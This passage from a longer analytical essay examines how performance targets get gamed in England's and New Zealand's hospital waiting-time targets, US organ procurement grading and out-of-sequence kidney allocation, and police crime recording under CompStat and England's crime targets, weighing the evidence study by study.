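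Patient surveys offer a check on the official figures, since patients had no stake in the rating. In 2002/03, 139 of the 158 acute hospital trusts officially got 90 per cent of patients through in under four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients surveyed said they had got through in that time. Two years later the official figure was 96 per cent and the survey figure 77 per cent. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but probably by about the same amount in each survey. The eight-point rise in the survey figure therefore suggests a real gain, and the 19-point gap between the later official and survey figures suggests that the official figure overstated it.

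In 2001 the National Audit Office reported that nine trusts had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists for elective care, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In some cases junior staff had followed a mistaken procedure, and in others the changes looked deliberate. The Audit Commission then spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three.

The worst harm that Bevan and Hood describe occurred at a large hospital that met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, though the harm involved no false records. The multitask model predicts this neglect of unmeasured work when it competes with measured work for the same clinic hours.

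In the studies that Bevan and Hood quote, between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations gamed their targets. This range is not an estimate for the NHS as a whole, because nobody audited the data systematically and most of the evidence surfaced by chance. Bevan and Hood suspect that ministers preferred not to look. They conclude that the reported improvement was dramatic, but that nobody knew how much of it was genuine.

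### Whether the four-hour limit saved lives

Kelman and Friedman looked for harm across English trusts between 2002 and 2007 and found none. If anything, quality seemed to have improved. *Implementing performance improvement in New Zealand emergency departments*, the published plan for a later research project, objects that the study looked only at deaths and hospital admissions, and that national statistics could easily miss gaming that took a different form in each hospital. The second objection seems stronger, because deaths, though a crude measure of quality, are what most people would want to know about and are much harder to fake than a departure time.

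Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, started from the spike in the records. Under the target, many patients left the emergency department just before four hours and few just after, a pattern economists call bunching. Without the target, the number leaving should change smoothly from one interval to the next. By estimating that smooth curve, economists can work out how many people a threshold affected and by how much. Gruber and colleagues estimate that the policy cut affected patients' time in the department by 21 minutes. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them, and mortality fell by 14 per cent.

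Recording a false departure time cannot keep a patient alive, so the fall in mortality suggests that the spike was not due only to false records. However, the result depends on the estimated curve and does not show why fewer people died. Admitting patients to stop the clock looks like gaming, but it might have saved some whom doctors would otherwise have sent home. In a summary on the economics site VoxEU, Gruber and colleagues report that mortality fell most in the groups of patients whose waits fell most, while larger rises in admissions did not go with larger falls in mortality. They favour shorter waits as the explanation but acknowledge that this part of the evidence is not causal.

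A later study of more than five million patients in England gives similar evidence. Patients who waited over five hours before admission were more likely to die within 30 days, with one extra death for every 82 patients delayed by six to eight hours, according to Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die*. Black (2022), in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, uses the study to defend the four-hour target against critics who call it arbitrary. The study was observational, and patients may wait longer because their cases are difficult or the hospital is short of staff, so the delay may not have caused all of the extra deaths.

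On balance, the four-hour target probably saved lives, even though hospitals gamed it.

### New Zealand's six-hour limit

In 2009 New Zealand adopted a gentler version of England's target, requiring hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 95 per cent of emergency patients within six hours. The health ministry published each district's results every three months, and the minister informally pressed chief executives who fell short, but there was no formal system of rewards and punishments like England's. Public reporting ended in 2018.

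*Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) studied four hospitals that handled over a quarter of the country's emergency visits. It used recorded lengths of stay from 2007 to 2012 and 68 interviews with staff.

The researchers had a simple test for false times. Of the patients whose recorded stay was between 360 and 369 minutes, about one in ten should have stayed exactly 360, the last minute that met the target. The actual share ranged from 11 to 38 per cent, according to Lines's (2020) commentary, *Games People Play*. The researchers also measured the spike in departures just before the limit among admitted patients. They took the percentage who left in the last 15 minutes and subtracted the average for the 15-minute intervals on either side. There was hardly any spike in 2009, but by 2012 it was over 8 percentage points at one hospital and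 around 4 at the others.

| | Within 6 hours, April–June 2009 | Within 6 hours, October–December 2012 | Excess of 360-minute stays, 2011–12 | Cost of implementation per visit (NZ$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 80.7% | 94.9% | Very high | 6.44 |
| Hospital 2 | 78.7% | 96.2% | Moderate | 15.14 |
| Hospital 3 | 62.6% | 84.8% | Moderate | 17.42 |
| Hospital 4 | 55.5% | 97.8% | Very high | 32.32 |

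Neither sign proves gaming by itself, because a nurse who rushes a patient to a ward at exactly six hours adds to both, and that patient really did leave on time. But in interviews, staff at all four hospitals described stopping the clock early, though the interviewer never asked about gaming. At Hospital 2, staff scanned patients out "even if they haven't actually physically left the department", a practice that the person describing it considered unsafe.

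Every hospital could game the target, because its own staff recorded the times and nobody independent checked them. The two that gamed it most were otherwise very different. At Hospital 1, a new chief executive put heavy pressure on the emergency staff but spent little on extra capacity. Staff moved patients into ward corridors, or into an assessment unit where the target no longer applied. At Hospital 4, the gaming came out of an organisation-wide plan. In early 2011 the hospital opened a larger emergency department with a short-stay unit, where staff could send patients who were close to the time limit when no ward bed was free.

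Hospital 4 also sent patients referred by family doctors straight to the short-stay unit but counted them as emergency visits. In 2012, 24 per cent of its recorded emergency patients stayed less than 15 minutes. Tenbensel and colleagues treat this as gaming because emergency staff never cared for these patients, and counting them made the 95 per cent target easier to reach. But the effect on the headline figure seems to have been small. Excluding the 24 per cent lowers the hospital's score from 97.8 per cent to about 97 per cent. Moving patients to the short-stay unit at the last minute could have mattered much more, but the published figures do not show how many of those moves were medically sensible.

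Hospital 3 had less gaming and was the only one of the four to end well short of the target. Its managers applied less pressure, and some clinicians refused to falsify departures. One told the interviewer that staff needed to know which patients were still in the department. A minister reading the league table would have seen that Hospital 3 performed worst, but not that it had less gaming.

Gaming was more common the closer a hospital came to the target, although Tenbensel and colleagues had expected struggling hospitals to game more. Patient flow improved in the first 18 months, and gaming intensified afterwards, once the new short-stay units gave staff somewhere to move patients. In *Beyond Targets*, Hamblin and Shuker (2020) describe gaming as "gilding the lily" of an initial, genuine improvement. They also point out that earlier research had mostly found gaming where money or jobs were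 at stake, whereas in New Zealand publicity and informal pressure were enough to cause it.

If this pattern holds elsewhere, an evaluation in a target's first year will overstate its lasting benefits, and one in its fourth year may miss its early benefits. The evidence is limited, though, because it comes from only four hospitals, most of them large.

### Paying to shorten the waiting list

The main English target today is for 92 per cent of patients to start planned treatment within 18 weeks of referral. The NHS last met this standard in 2016, and the government has promised to meet it again by 2029. The interim target was 65 per cent by March 2026. Individual trusts also had goals, including a rise of at least five percentage points from November 2024, and no more than 1 per cent of waits were to exceed a year.

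The NHS met the national 65 per cent target but missed four other elective targets, according to the Health Foundation, a charity that studies health policy. Its deputy policy director said in Healthcare Management's *NHS hits interim 18-week waiting target* that four in ten trusts had not met their own interim target.

An 18-week limit gives no one a reason to treat a patient in ten weeks. *Half of ICBs delaying patient care by imposing 'minimum waiting times'* (Dean, 2026) reports a *BMJ* investigation which found that 17 of the 36 boards that plan and pay for local care in England impose *minimum* waits of 12 to 16 weeks for operations such as hip replacements and cataract surgery. The boards do this to manage tight budgets, and the target permits it because the minimum waits are shorter than 18 weeks.

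The waiting list fell from 7.22 million to 7.10 million in March 2026 (Simons, *NHS wait list down to 7.1 million as interim 18-week target met*, 2026). The list counts courses of treatment, or "pathways", so a patient waiting for two counts twice. Experts told the *Health Service Journal* that most of that month's improvement came from a record spike in "unreported removals" (*Elective target hit after spike in ‘unreported removals’*). In April the list grew again and progress on waiting times stalled (Nuffield Trust, *Waiting list progress stalls after NHS ‘sprint’*, 2026).

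The number of unreported removals in a month is the amount by which the waiting list at the end of the month is shorter than expected. The expected length is the length at the start of the month, plus new referrals, minus the pathways that hospitals reported as complete. Some unreported removals are duplicates, some are patients who missed a first appointment, and many are patients whose treatment a hospital recorded too late for the monthly return.

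Hospitals find many of these entries by validation, which means checking whether each person on the list still needs to be there. The NHS has paid for this since April 2025. Stuart Andrew, the opposition's health spokesman, collected ministers' answers about the payments in *Repeated parliamentary attempts to obtain information on NHS waiting-list validation and removals* (2026). The NHS paid £33 for each "clock stop", or recorded end to a wait, above an agreed baseline, and spent £32.5 million in 2025–26. If all of that was paid at the standard rate, it covered about 986,000 clock stops.

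There are legitimate reasons to pay hospitals for removing patients from the list. A list that includes people who have died or had their operation privately is a bad measure of need, and hospitals waste appointments on them. But the £33 payment rewards hospitals only for removing people who should not be on the list, not for finding people who are missing from it. Watson and Fisher (2025), in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*, describe a booking system that automatically drops some referrals after 180 days without action, and hospitals do not always include those patients in their returns.

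During a "validation sprint" from April to June 2025, hospitals made around 250,000 more removals than in the same period a year earlier. The timing suggests that the payments had an effect. However, trusts had also been told to validate every wait at 12 weeks and every 12 weeks after that, and there was no comparison group of unpaid hospitals. The health department did not estimate value for money and does not hold a central count of the pathways that validation removed.

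It is easier to show that unreported removals affected the list. In May 2025, hospitals completed only 86 pathways for every 100 new referrals, so Watson and Fisher conclude that reported completions could not explain why the list was falling. Sky News' *Nearly one fifth of improvement to hospital waiting list under Labour* puts unreported removals at 4.6 million in the government's first 18 months, up from 4.3 million in the previous 18. That increase of roughly 300,000 is nearly as large as the 330,000 fall in the list during the government's first 18 months.

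In Healthcare Management's *Government denies massaging NHS waiting lists*, the government replied that hospitals were completing 55,000 more pathways a month than before, while removals through validation had risen by only 13,500. On those figures, validation accounted for about a fifth of the extra removals. That increase could still be nearly as large as the whole fall in the list, because the list changes by the small difference between removals, of which there were 21.8 million in 2025–26, and a similar number of additions. A modest rise in removals can therefore account for most of the change.

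The government's split also does not fully separate validation from care. NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* (2026) explains that a pathway closed through validation may be counted as completed if the hospital records it in time. Completed pathways include patients who died, declined treatment or went back to their family doctor, and only about half end because treatment has started. Some of the 986,000 paid clock stops could therefore be among the 55,000 extra completions a month that ministers cite as care.

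NHS England reasonably argues that unreported removals are neither new nor sinister. They made up 17 per cent of all removals before the pandemic and 14 per cent since 2021. In 2025, at least 73 per cent of them involved some hospital care, compared with at least 87 per cent of reported completions. Where hospitals recorded a reason, it was the start of treatment in 49 per cent of cases, almost the same share as for completed pathways. But they recorded a reason for only 113,000 of the roughly three million unreported removals that year.

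Nobody can tell from the published data how many people lost their place on the waiting list while they still needed treatment. In July 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation told Andrew that the statistics do not clearly distinguish treated patients from those removed without treatment, or identify those who later went back on the list. NHS England planned to study the reasons for removal more closely in summer and autumn 2026.

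## Organ procurement in the United States: a performance measure against the order of the waiting list

Organs for transplant are scarce in the United States, and a patient who is repeatedly passed over may die before one comes. The order of the waiting list therefore matters more than its length, which is the main subject of the argument over England's list. In December 2020 the federal government decided to grade the organisations that obtain organs from deceased donors, partly by how many of those organs are transplanted. Over the next four years, these organisations sent a fast-growing share of kidneys to people who were not next in line.

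### How a kidney reaches a patient

About 55 organ procurement organisations, each with its own territory, arrange the recovery of organs and help match them to patients. ABC News' *US moves to shut a Kentucky organ donation group, citing safety failures* (2026) explains that a hospital doctor must declare the donor dead before the organisation can take charge. More than 100,000 people are on the national waiting list, and the vast majority need a kidney.

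Each donor's kidneys get their own ranking of compatible patients, called a match run, so there is no single queue. Waiting time counts most, according to *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026). Extra priority goes to children, patients near the donor, and patients whose immune systems would attack most donors' kidneys.

This formula reflects a judgement about fairness, and the national transplant network has revised it several times to make it fairer. Since 2014, waiting time has run from the start of long-term dialysis, even if the patient joined the list much later. In 2023 the network restored waiting time to Black patients who had lost it because of a race-based equation for kidney function. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) describes both changes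 as attempts to reduce disparities. The formula also takes some account of efficiency, by giving patients expected to live longest after a transplant priority for the best kidneys.

The procurement organisation contacts transplant centres in the order of the ranking, and each centre accepts or declines the kidney for its own patient. Surgeons often decline, perhaps because the kidney looks poor or the patient is temporarily too ill. Ashlagi and Roth (2026) note in *Out of Sequence Offers* that many kidneys are offered hundreds or even thousands of times. The kidney deteriorates on ice while the offers continue, and after enough hours it becomes unusable.

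An organisation that fears losing a kidney can place it *out of sequence*. It stops following the ranking and offers the kidney to a centre it thinks likely to accept, often as an "open offer" that lets the centre choose any of its patients. The centres it skips may never learn about the kidney. Out-of-sequence placement was once rare, and there was no national standard for when an organisation could use it.

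### The three tiers

The 2020 rule came from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that certifies procurement organisations. Lopez, Mohan and Schold (2023), in *Population Characteristics and Organ Procurement Organization Performance Metrics*, describe its two measures. Both use as their denominator the number of people aged 75 or younger who died in hospital in the organisation's territory from a cause consistent with donation. The donation rate is donors as a percentage of those deaths, and the transplant rate is transplanted organs as a percentage of them, adjusted for age. If a territory had 1,000 such deaths, 100 donors and 300 transplanted organs, its donation rate would be 10 per cent and its transplant rate, before adjustment, 30 per cent.

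| Tier | Position among all organisations | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top quarter on both rates | Keeps its territory for four years and may bid for others |
| 2 | At or above the median on both, but outside the top quarter on at least one | Must compete to keep its territory |
| 3 | Below the median on either | Faces decertification and replacement, unless it wins an appeal |

CMS calculates the rates every year but bases certification for the next four years on a single year's figures. The first decisions under the rule fall in 2026. Because the thresholds depend on other organisations' performance, an organisation can improve and still drop a tier.

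The count of deaths comes from outside the organisations, which makes it hard for them to manipulate. *Organ retrieval and collection of health information for donation*, which describes records from six procurement organisations, shows that the choice of denominator can reverse the trend. Between 2015 and 2020, the number of patients referred to the six rose greatly, while the number of qualifying deaths stayed flat. Donors rose as a share of deaths but fell slightly as a share of referrals, so a regulator relying on the organisations' own records would have seen a decline.

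But the outside count includes people whose medical conditions ruled out donation. CMS accepted that the count was inaccurate but argued that it was good enough for comparing organisations, since it correlated highly with a corrected count. Rosenthal (2026), in *Statistical Behavior of the Rank-order and Tiering Metric*, tested this argument with 10,000 simulations of the error. At least two organisations changed tier in every simulation, and the median was ten, or nearly a fifth of all the organisations. An organisation near a cut-off can therefore be put in the wrong tier even if the two counts correlate highly across the country.

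Neither rate depends on who receives the organ. A kidney adds one transplant whether it goes to the ninth person in the ranking or the nine-hundredth, and a discarded kidney adds nothing. Skipping people improves an organisation's figures only if the kidney would otherwise have been discarded, but the organisation cannot be sure of that in advance. Because a discard lowers its score and harm to the skipped patients does not, even a small risk of a discard becomes a reason to abandon the ranking early. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, the organisation has two tasks, and the rule rewards it for getting kidneys transplanted but relies on goodwill for following the ranking.

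### How fast the practice grew

In 2020, procurement organisations placed 340 kidneys out of sequence, 2.3 per cent of all kidney transplants from deceased donors. By 2023 they placed 2,931, or 15.8 per cent, according to *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities*, a study by Mohan and colleagues. At first a few organisations made most of these placements, but the practice spread to 91 per cent of all organisations. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every organisation has an equal share of the placements and approaches 1 when a single organisation has them all, fell from 0.89 to 0.47.

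Yu and colleagues extended the count to 2024, when it reached 4,595 kidneys, or 22.6 per cent. The table adds up their yearly figures. Its last column covers donors with one kidney placed in sequence and the other out of sequence, and shows the position in the ranking where the organisation first recorded a departure from the order.

| Year | Kidneys placed out of sequence | Of these, one of a pair | Median position at first departure |
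|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 328 | 97 | 393 |
| 2021 | 789 | 323 | 66 |
| 2022 | 2,089 | 881 | 46 |
| 2023 | 3,489 | 1,315 | 27 |
| 2024 | 4,595 | 1,698 | 28 |

The two studies' counts for 2023 differ by more than 500 kidneys, so comparing 2,931 with 4,595 exaggerates the growth in the final year. Yu and colleagues' count alone gives growth of 32 per cent.

Much of the disagreement is probably about coding. An organisation that skips a patient is supposed to enter one of a few official codes, but some chose "other" and typed an explanation. Yu and colleagues searched these explanations for words such as "expedited" and "aggressive". *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation leads to underrecognition* found 430 transplants of this kind in 2023, about 12 per cent of the out-of-sequence total. Five organisations accounted for 66 per cent of the 430. The cause could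 be sloppy record-keeping or concealment, and the codes don't show which. Some out-of-sequence transplants probably remain uncounted, because centres must enter ordinary refusals for certain open offers.

### One kidney of a pair

Mohan and colleagues found that 41 per cent of the kidneys placed out of sequence scored below 50 on the Kidney Donor Profile Index, the standard measure of quality. The index runs from 0 to 100 per cent, with lower scores for kidneys likely to last longer. This finding counts against the usual defence of placing kidneys out of sequence, which is that they were poor and few surgeons wanted them, so working through the ranking would have wasted time.

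That doesn't refute the defence, because the index uses only what is known about the donor before surgery. Ashlagi and Roth point out that a young donor's kidney may score well and then have a bad biopsy. They cite research on centres that refuse a kidney for several of their patients at once. After three such refusals before the organ was recovered, kidneys scoring in the best 20 per cent were about as hard to place as those scoring between 61 and 85.

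Yu and colleagues avoided the weakness of the index by comparing two kidneys from the same donor. The donor's age, medical history and cause of death are the same for both, so a poor donor should make both hard to place. Yet in 4,313 pairs, a centre accepted one kidney in the ordinary order, at a median position of 9, and the organisation then placed the other out of sequence. These second kidneys made up 38 per cent of all out-of-sequence transplants between 2020 and 2024.

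Poor kidney quality also does not easily explain what the organisations did next. Only 14 per cent of the second kidneys went to the centre that had accepted the first, although it was the obvious one to approach. The others travelled a median of 171 nautical miles, compared with 99 for those that went to the same centre. By 2024 organisations were departing from the ranking after offers to about ten centres, at a median position of 28, although a kidney is commonly defined as hard to place only from position 100.

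Some of this has innocent explanations. One kidney may have a cyst or a damaged artery that the other lacks, and the national data do not record such differences. The right kidney also has a shorter vein and can be harder to implant. Right kidneys made up 58 per cent of those placed out of sequence but only 42 per cent of their partners, which suggests that surgeons did not see the kidneys in a pair as quite interchangeable. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that a centre may not want to double its risk by taking both kidneys from a doubtful donor.

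A more serious limitation is that the study includes only transplanted kidneys. If an organisation followed the ranking and the second kidney was discarded, the study leaves out that pair, so it cannot show how often the fear of a discard was justified. The pairs are strong evidence against bad donors as the general explanation, but weaker evidence that the second kidney was never at risk of discard.

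### Who moved up and who lost out

The same pairs show who benefited, because the donors are identical on both sides.

| Recipients | Kidney placed in sequence | Kidney placed out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Median position in the ranking | 9 | 462 |
| Transplanted before needing dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Median years on dialysis, for the rest | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
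| College degree | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| White | 50.9% | 55.4% |
| Asian | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Women | 43.1% | 33.9% |

Some of these differences would arise from the ranking itself, even if no centre favoured insured patients. A patient at position 462 has probably waited less time than one at position 9, and people who join the list before they need dialysis tend to have had good medical care early. But the ranking existed partly to stop such advantages from deciding who got a kidney, and bypassing it allowed them to affect that decision again.

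The gains were also uneven between hospitals. Mohan and colleagues report that a small number of transplant centres received a third of all out-of-sequence kidneys, so a patient's chance of getting one depended partly on being registered at a centre that procurement organisations considered willing to accept them.

The effect on the skipped patients is harder to determine. Between 2020 and 2024, procurement organisations recorded about 13.8 million offers that they did not make because they were trying to place a kidney quickly. That figure can include the same patient many times, and many of the offers would have ended in refusal. Some patients may have done better by waiting. *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions* examines a related practice, in which transplant programmes themselves skip patients. Its starting hypothesis is that programmes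 do this when they judge that those patients can wait for a better kidney. That reasoning does not easily apply to procurement organisations, which have never examined the patients they skip.

Yu and colleagues found no significant difference between the recipients of the two kidneys in survival or in how long the kidney lasted, even though the out-of-sequence kidneys had spent a median of 24 hours on ice, compared with 19 for the others. This suggests that most of the out-of-sequence kidneys were good, but not that centres used their freedom to find patients who would benefit more.

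### Whether fewer kidneys went to waste

Many people would accept some unfairness if skipping the ranking saved kidneys that would otherwise be discarded. Mohan and colleagues found no appreciable improvement in the use of recovered kidneys between 2020 and 2023, while the out-of-sequence share rose almost sevenfold. Skipping the ranking may still have saved some kidneys, because procurement organisations were recovering more kidneys of marginal quality in those years, and the discard rate might have risen if they had kept strictly to the ranking.

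He and colleagues compared the year to October 2024 with the year to October 2025, which gives a rough test of what happens when out-of-sequence allocation becomes less common. The out-of-sequence share fell from 20.2 to 16.8 per cent. Kidney use improved, whereas it should have got worse if the practice had been preventing much waste. Surgeons transplanted 72.0 per cent of recovered kidneys in the second year, up from 69.7 per cent, and the number left unused fell from 9,083 to 8,047.

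The decline was limited to kidneys scoring 85 or below on the quality index; among the worst kidneys, those scoring above 85, the out-of-sequence share stayed at about 30 per cent. This is roughly what one would hope for if organisations had been departing from the ranking unnecessarily for good kidneys but with more reason for bad ones.

Other things changed at the same time. In October 2024 the transplant network removed the donor's race and hepatitis C status from the index, which moved many kidneys into better-scoring categories and changed who was first in line for them. Organisations also recovered about 1,200 fewer kidneys, perhaps including fewer doubtful ones. In August 2025 federal officials acted against out-of-sequence placement, promising standard definitions and a public dashboard. He and colleagues describe a notable turning point afterwards, but only about three months of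 the study period remained. To account for the whole decline alone, the federal action would have had to cut the share in those months from 20 per cent to below 7.

On this evidence, the large expansion of out-of-sequence placement seems to have saved few kidneys overall, though it may well have saved some of the lowest-quality ones.

### How much of this the rule caused

The strongest evidence in the rule's favour comes from *Organ Procurement Following the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services Performance Evaluations* (Bae, Sweat and colleagues, 2025), which found that low-performing procurement organisations recovered more organs after CMS released its first performance report in September 2021. They also narrowed the gap with high performers in both donation and transplant rates. The paper reports that only 10 per cent of potential donors became donors in 2020, and that 4,639 people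 died in 2024 while waiting for an organ from a deceased donor. The rule was meant to increase organ recovery, and critics of out-of-sequence placement should count this improvement as a benefit.

Much of the narrowing involved older donors, whose organs are less likely to be usable, and Bae and colleagues warn that this may limit further gains in transplants. The donation rate may encourage the use of older donors because it has no age adjustment beyond the cut-off at 75, and one transplanted organ is enough for someone to count as a donor.

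The low-performing organisations also placed more organs out of sequence. This is consistent with the threat of decertification driving the practice, since they were most at risk. But by 2024 all 56 organisations then operating were placing single kidneys from pairs out of sequence, including those with good scores. Either the good performers felt threatened too, which is possible when organisations are graded against each other, or something other than the threat led all of them to do it.

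The main rival explanation is a change to the ranking. On 15 March 2021, three months after CMS published the rule, the transplant network stopped giving priority to patients in the donor's local territory and began offering kidneys first within a circle of 250 nautical miles, to reduce geographic unfairness. *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation* reports that the change brought more transplants but also more offers and, for some kidneys, longer searches. An organisation dealing with many unfamiliar centres has a reason to depart from the list's order even without a performance measure.

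The growth in marginal organs is another explanation, but it is not entirely separate from the rule. If the rule led organisations to recover more organs from older donors, and those organs were harder to place, then the rule indirectly caused some of the effect of marginal organs.

According to He and colleagues, out-of-sequence placement of organs began to rise in 2019, before either the rule or the circles, so neither can have started the rise. The steep part came after both, but yearly totals cannot separate the effects of two changes made three months apart. Both changes also applied nationwide, so there was no unaffected group of organisations to compare, whereas Scotland and Wales provided a comparison for England's waiting-time targets.

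The rule probably contributed to the rise in out-of-sequence placement, because the incentive is clear and low performers responded to their grades in other ways. No study has measured how much of the rise it caused, so the evidence does not support the claim that it caused most of it.

### The rule in 2026

In January 2026 CMS proposed a revision, *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Organ Procurement Organizations Conditions for Coverage* (2026), that would keep the tiers and their focus on the volume of donors and transplants. CMS can already decertify an organisation urgently for "unsound medical practices", but the regulations do not define the term. The revision would define it to cover dangerous failures in allocation as well as in the care of donors.

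At present, a pancreas sent for research counts as a transplanted organ, although no patient receives it. CMS has proposed removing these pancreases from the transplant rate. They would still count towards the donation rate, because Congress required the agency to count pancreases used in research on islet cells, which make insulin. A person who gave only a pancreas for research would therefore still count as a donor, and an organisation could raise its donation rate without helping anybody on the waiting list.

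In August 2025 LifeLink Foundation, Iowa Donor Network and other procurement organisations sued in Florida to block the rule, arguing that the rates depend heavily on factors beyond their control (Bloomberg Law, *Organ Transplant Groups Sue to Block HHS ‘Hunger Games’ Rule*, 2025). In a later suit, New England Donor Services also argued that competition for territories conflicts with the law, which assigns one organisation to each area (Crowell & Moring, *Regulatory uncertainty ahead for organ transplant system*).

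Much of the Florida case depended on whether the organisations could sue before CMS had decertified anyone. Crowell & Moring's *Jurisdiction Under Scrutiny in OPO Challenge to 2020 Final Rule* (2026) reported in June that CMS intended to finalise its January proposal before announcing its decisions at the end of the year. By early October the judge had allowed the rule to go ahead, according to Law360's *Organ Procurement Rule Could Spur 'Perverse Incentives'*.

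The best-known decertification case of 2026 is based on patient safety rather than the organisation's tier. On 5 August the health department began proceedings against Network for Hope, which serves Kentucky and parts of three neighbouring states. *HHS Begins Decertifying Organ Donation Group Over Safety Failures* (Vikram, 2026) lists the stated grounds as persistent deficiencies in evaluating donors, reviewing adverse events, clinical oversight and administration. One allegation is that in 2021 Network for Hope's predecessor pressed a hospital to go ahead with plans to withdraw life support and recover organs from a man who was showing signs of waking from a drug overdose. The man survived. Network for Hope disputes the decision and plans to appeal.

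These reports don't connect the alleged failures to the performance rates. They do show that the rates leave out a lot, since an organisation could score well on both while frightening the public. ABC News reports that publicity about the Kentucky cases led to a spike in people across the country removing themselves from donor registers.

Critics of the rates have alternatives, but each has a drawback. Excluding deaths in which a medical condition ruled out donation would address Rosenthal's objection, but it requires clinical detail, and if the procurement organisations supplied that detail, they would influence their own scores. Dividing donors by referrals has the same weakness.

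Ashlagi and Roth instead propose an adaptive list, which would re-rank patients after each refusal using whatever doctors had since learned about the kidney. After a bad biopsy, for example, a published rule rather than a private telephone call could direct the kidney towards older patients willing to take it. Britain already has a fast-track scheme that offers a kidney to every centre at once after a few refusals related to the organ, and the accepting centre with the highest-priority patient gets it. Britain has only 12 centres and the United States has more than 200, so Ashlagi and Roth suggest approaching the American centres in batches and testing different versions of the scheme by experiment. They also propose that organisations record the open offers that nobody accepts. These offers are currently missing from the data, so nobody can calculate how often an open offer succeeds.

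## Police crime figures as targets, and as data for prediction

Police forces have far more control over the figures used to judge them than organ procurement organisations, which the American government grades against a count of deaths that they do not compile. Officers decide whether an event was a crime, and which one, and the published total is the sum of those decisions. Some departments also feed the same records into software that predicts where the next crimes will happen.

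### How recorded crime became a target

The New York City Police Department (NYPD) began holding CompStat (short for "compare statistics") meetings in 1994 under Commissioner William Bratton. At these regular meetings, senior officers question precinct commanders about maps and counts of crime in their areas, especially "index" crimes, a list of serious offences such as murder, robbery and burglary. Eterno, Verma and Silverman (2014), in *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting*, quote a retired officer who said that commanders' positions and promotions depended on CompStat. Many other departments have copied the system. The NYPD advertises a fall of nearly 80 per cent in index crime since 1990.

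In England and Wales, central government set targets for reducing crime in the early 2000s. In 2002 the police adopted a National Crime Recording Standard, which required officers to record a crime if the victim's account made it more likely than not that one had occurred and no credible evidence contradicted it. Forces therefore had to reduce recorded crime just as a new rule was increasing it. The police inspectorate, then called HMIC, later admitted that it had strongly promoted the target culture. The Home Secretary abolished the national targets in 2010, but some forces kept local ones.

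### How a crime drops out of the count

The first opportunity to lower recorded crime comes before a report is written. Rutgers' book review *The Crime Numbers Game* quotes a New York police union official who alleged in 2004 that managers made reporting difficult so that victims would give up. Adrian Schoolcraft, a New York officer, taped supervisors telling whole shifts not to take robbery reports from victims who were unwilling to return to the station. According to Eterno and colleagues, the department's internal investigation later confirmed his allegations.

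If a victim did get through, a call-handler in most English forces opened an incident record, and the officer who visited decided whether to record a crime. HMIC's *Crime-recording* (2014) describes a woman who heard someone scraping at her patio door lock at night and then running away when she turned on the light. Officers told her it was only a suspicious act, because they could not know what the person had intended. Under the rules, they should have recorded an attempted burglary.

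An officer who accepts that there was a crime can still *downgrade* it by recording it as something less serious. Robbery is theft with force, so an officer can easily record only the theft or only the assault. In one English case, an attacker punched and kicked a young woman and took her trainers and house keys. The first officer recorded a robbery, but an investigator later decided that the trainers had probably fallen off and changed the record to an assault. Retired New York officers described similar methods, such as recording a robbery as a minor theft plus a minor assault, a burglary as a trespass, and stolen goods as lost property, or undervaluing stolen goods to keep the theft below the threshold for grand larceny.

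A supervisor can also cancel the record. This is right if, for example, the owner of a "stolen" car remembers parking it in another street. But when HMIC checked 3,246 cancelled records of violence, robbery and rape, it found that the police should not have cancelled 664 of them, including 220 rapes.

### Retired officers' accounts

Eterno and colleagues emailed 4,069 retired NYPD officers in 2012 and analysed 1,770 anonymous replies. They asked whether respondents personally knew of crime reports being changed to make the numbers look better and, on a scale from 1 to 10, how much pressure precinct staff had been under.

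| Year of retirement | Knew of altered reports | Knew of five or more instances | Pressure to downgrade index crimes | Pressure to report accurately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1993 | 30.3% | 15% | 3.77 | 5.25 |
| 1994–2001 | 34.5% | 13% | 4.16 | 5.75 |
| 2002–2012 | 55.5% | 28% | 5.63 | 5.28 |

Police were evidently altering reports before CompStat arrived in 1994, and the survey answers about it changed little at first. In CompStat's early years, managers pressed harder for accuracy as well as for less crime. The large change came among respondents who retired after 2001, who reported that pressure to downgrade crimes rose and pressure to be accurate fell back. Gaming in New Zealand's hospitals similarly intensified after the early improvements. Perhaps New York's commanders also found it harder to reduce crime further by honest means once it had already fallen a long way, though the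 survey cannot show this.

The trend is less certain than the table suggests. The survey groups officers by when they retired, so someone who left in 2003 may have been describing 1996. The earliest group had retired at least 18 years before the survey and may have forgotten more. Most importantly, the survey measures how many officers knew of an altered report, not how many reports officers altered. *NYPD's Compstat* (Eterno and Silverman, 2010) studied the same pressure using an earlier survey of mid-level managers, which shares this last limit.

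In January 2011, Commissioner Raymond Kelly appointed three former federal prosecutors to review the NYPD's crime reporting. One died before the review was finished. The other two examined the department's own audits from 2009 to 2011 and reported in 2013. They called the audit programme "robust" and "professional", according to DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013). But they also concluded that misclassification might have "an appreciable effect on certain reported crime rates" (Morganteen, 2013), and that the department's methods for catching it had several weaknesses.

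Eterno and colleagues object that the committee reviewed the auditing system without examining the written complaints. The committee acknowledged that "egregious" errors persisted in some precincts after supervisors had checked the reports. It thought this could mean that supervisors were checking badly or, at worst, taking part in the downgrading.

### How much of New York's fall in crime was real

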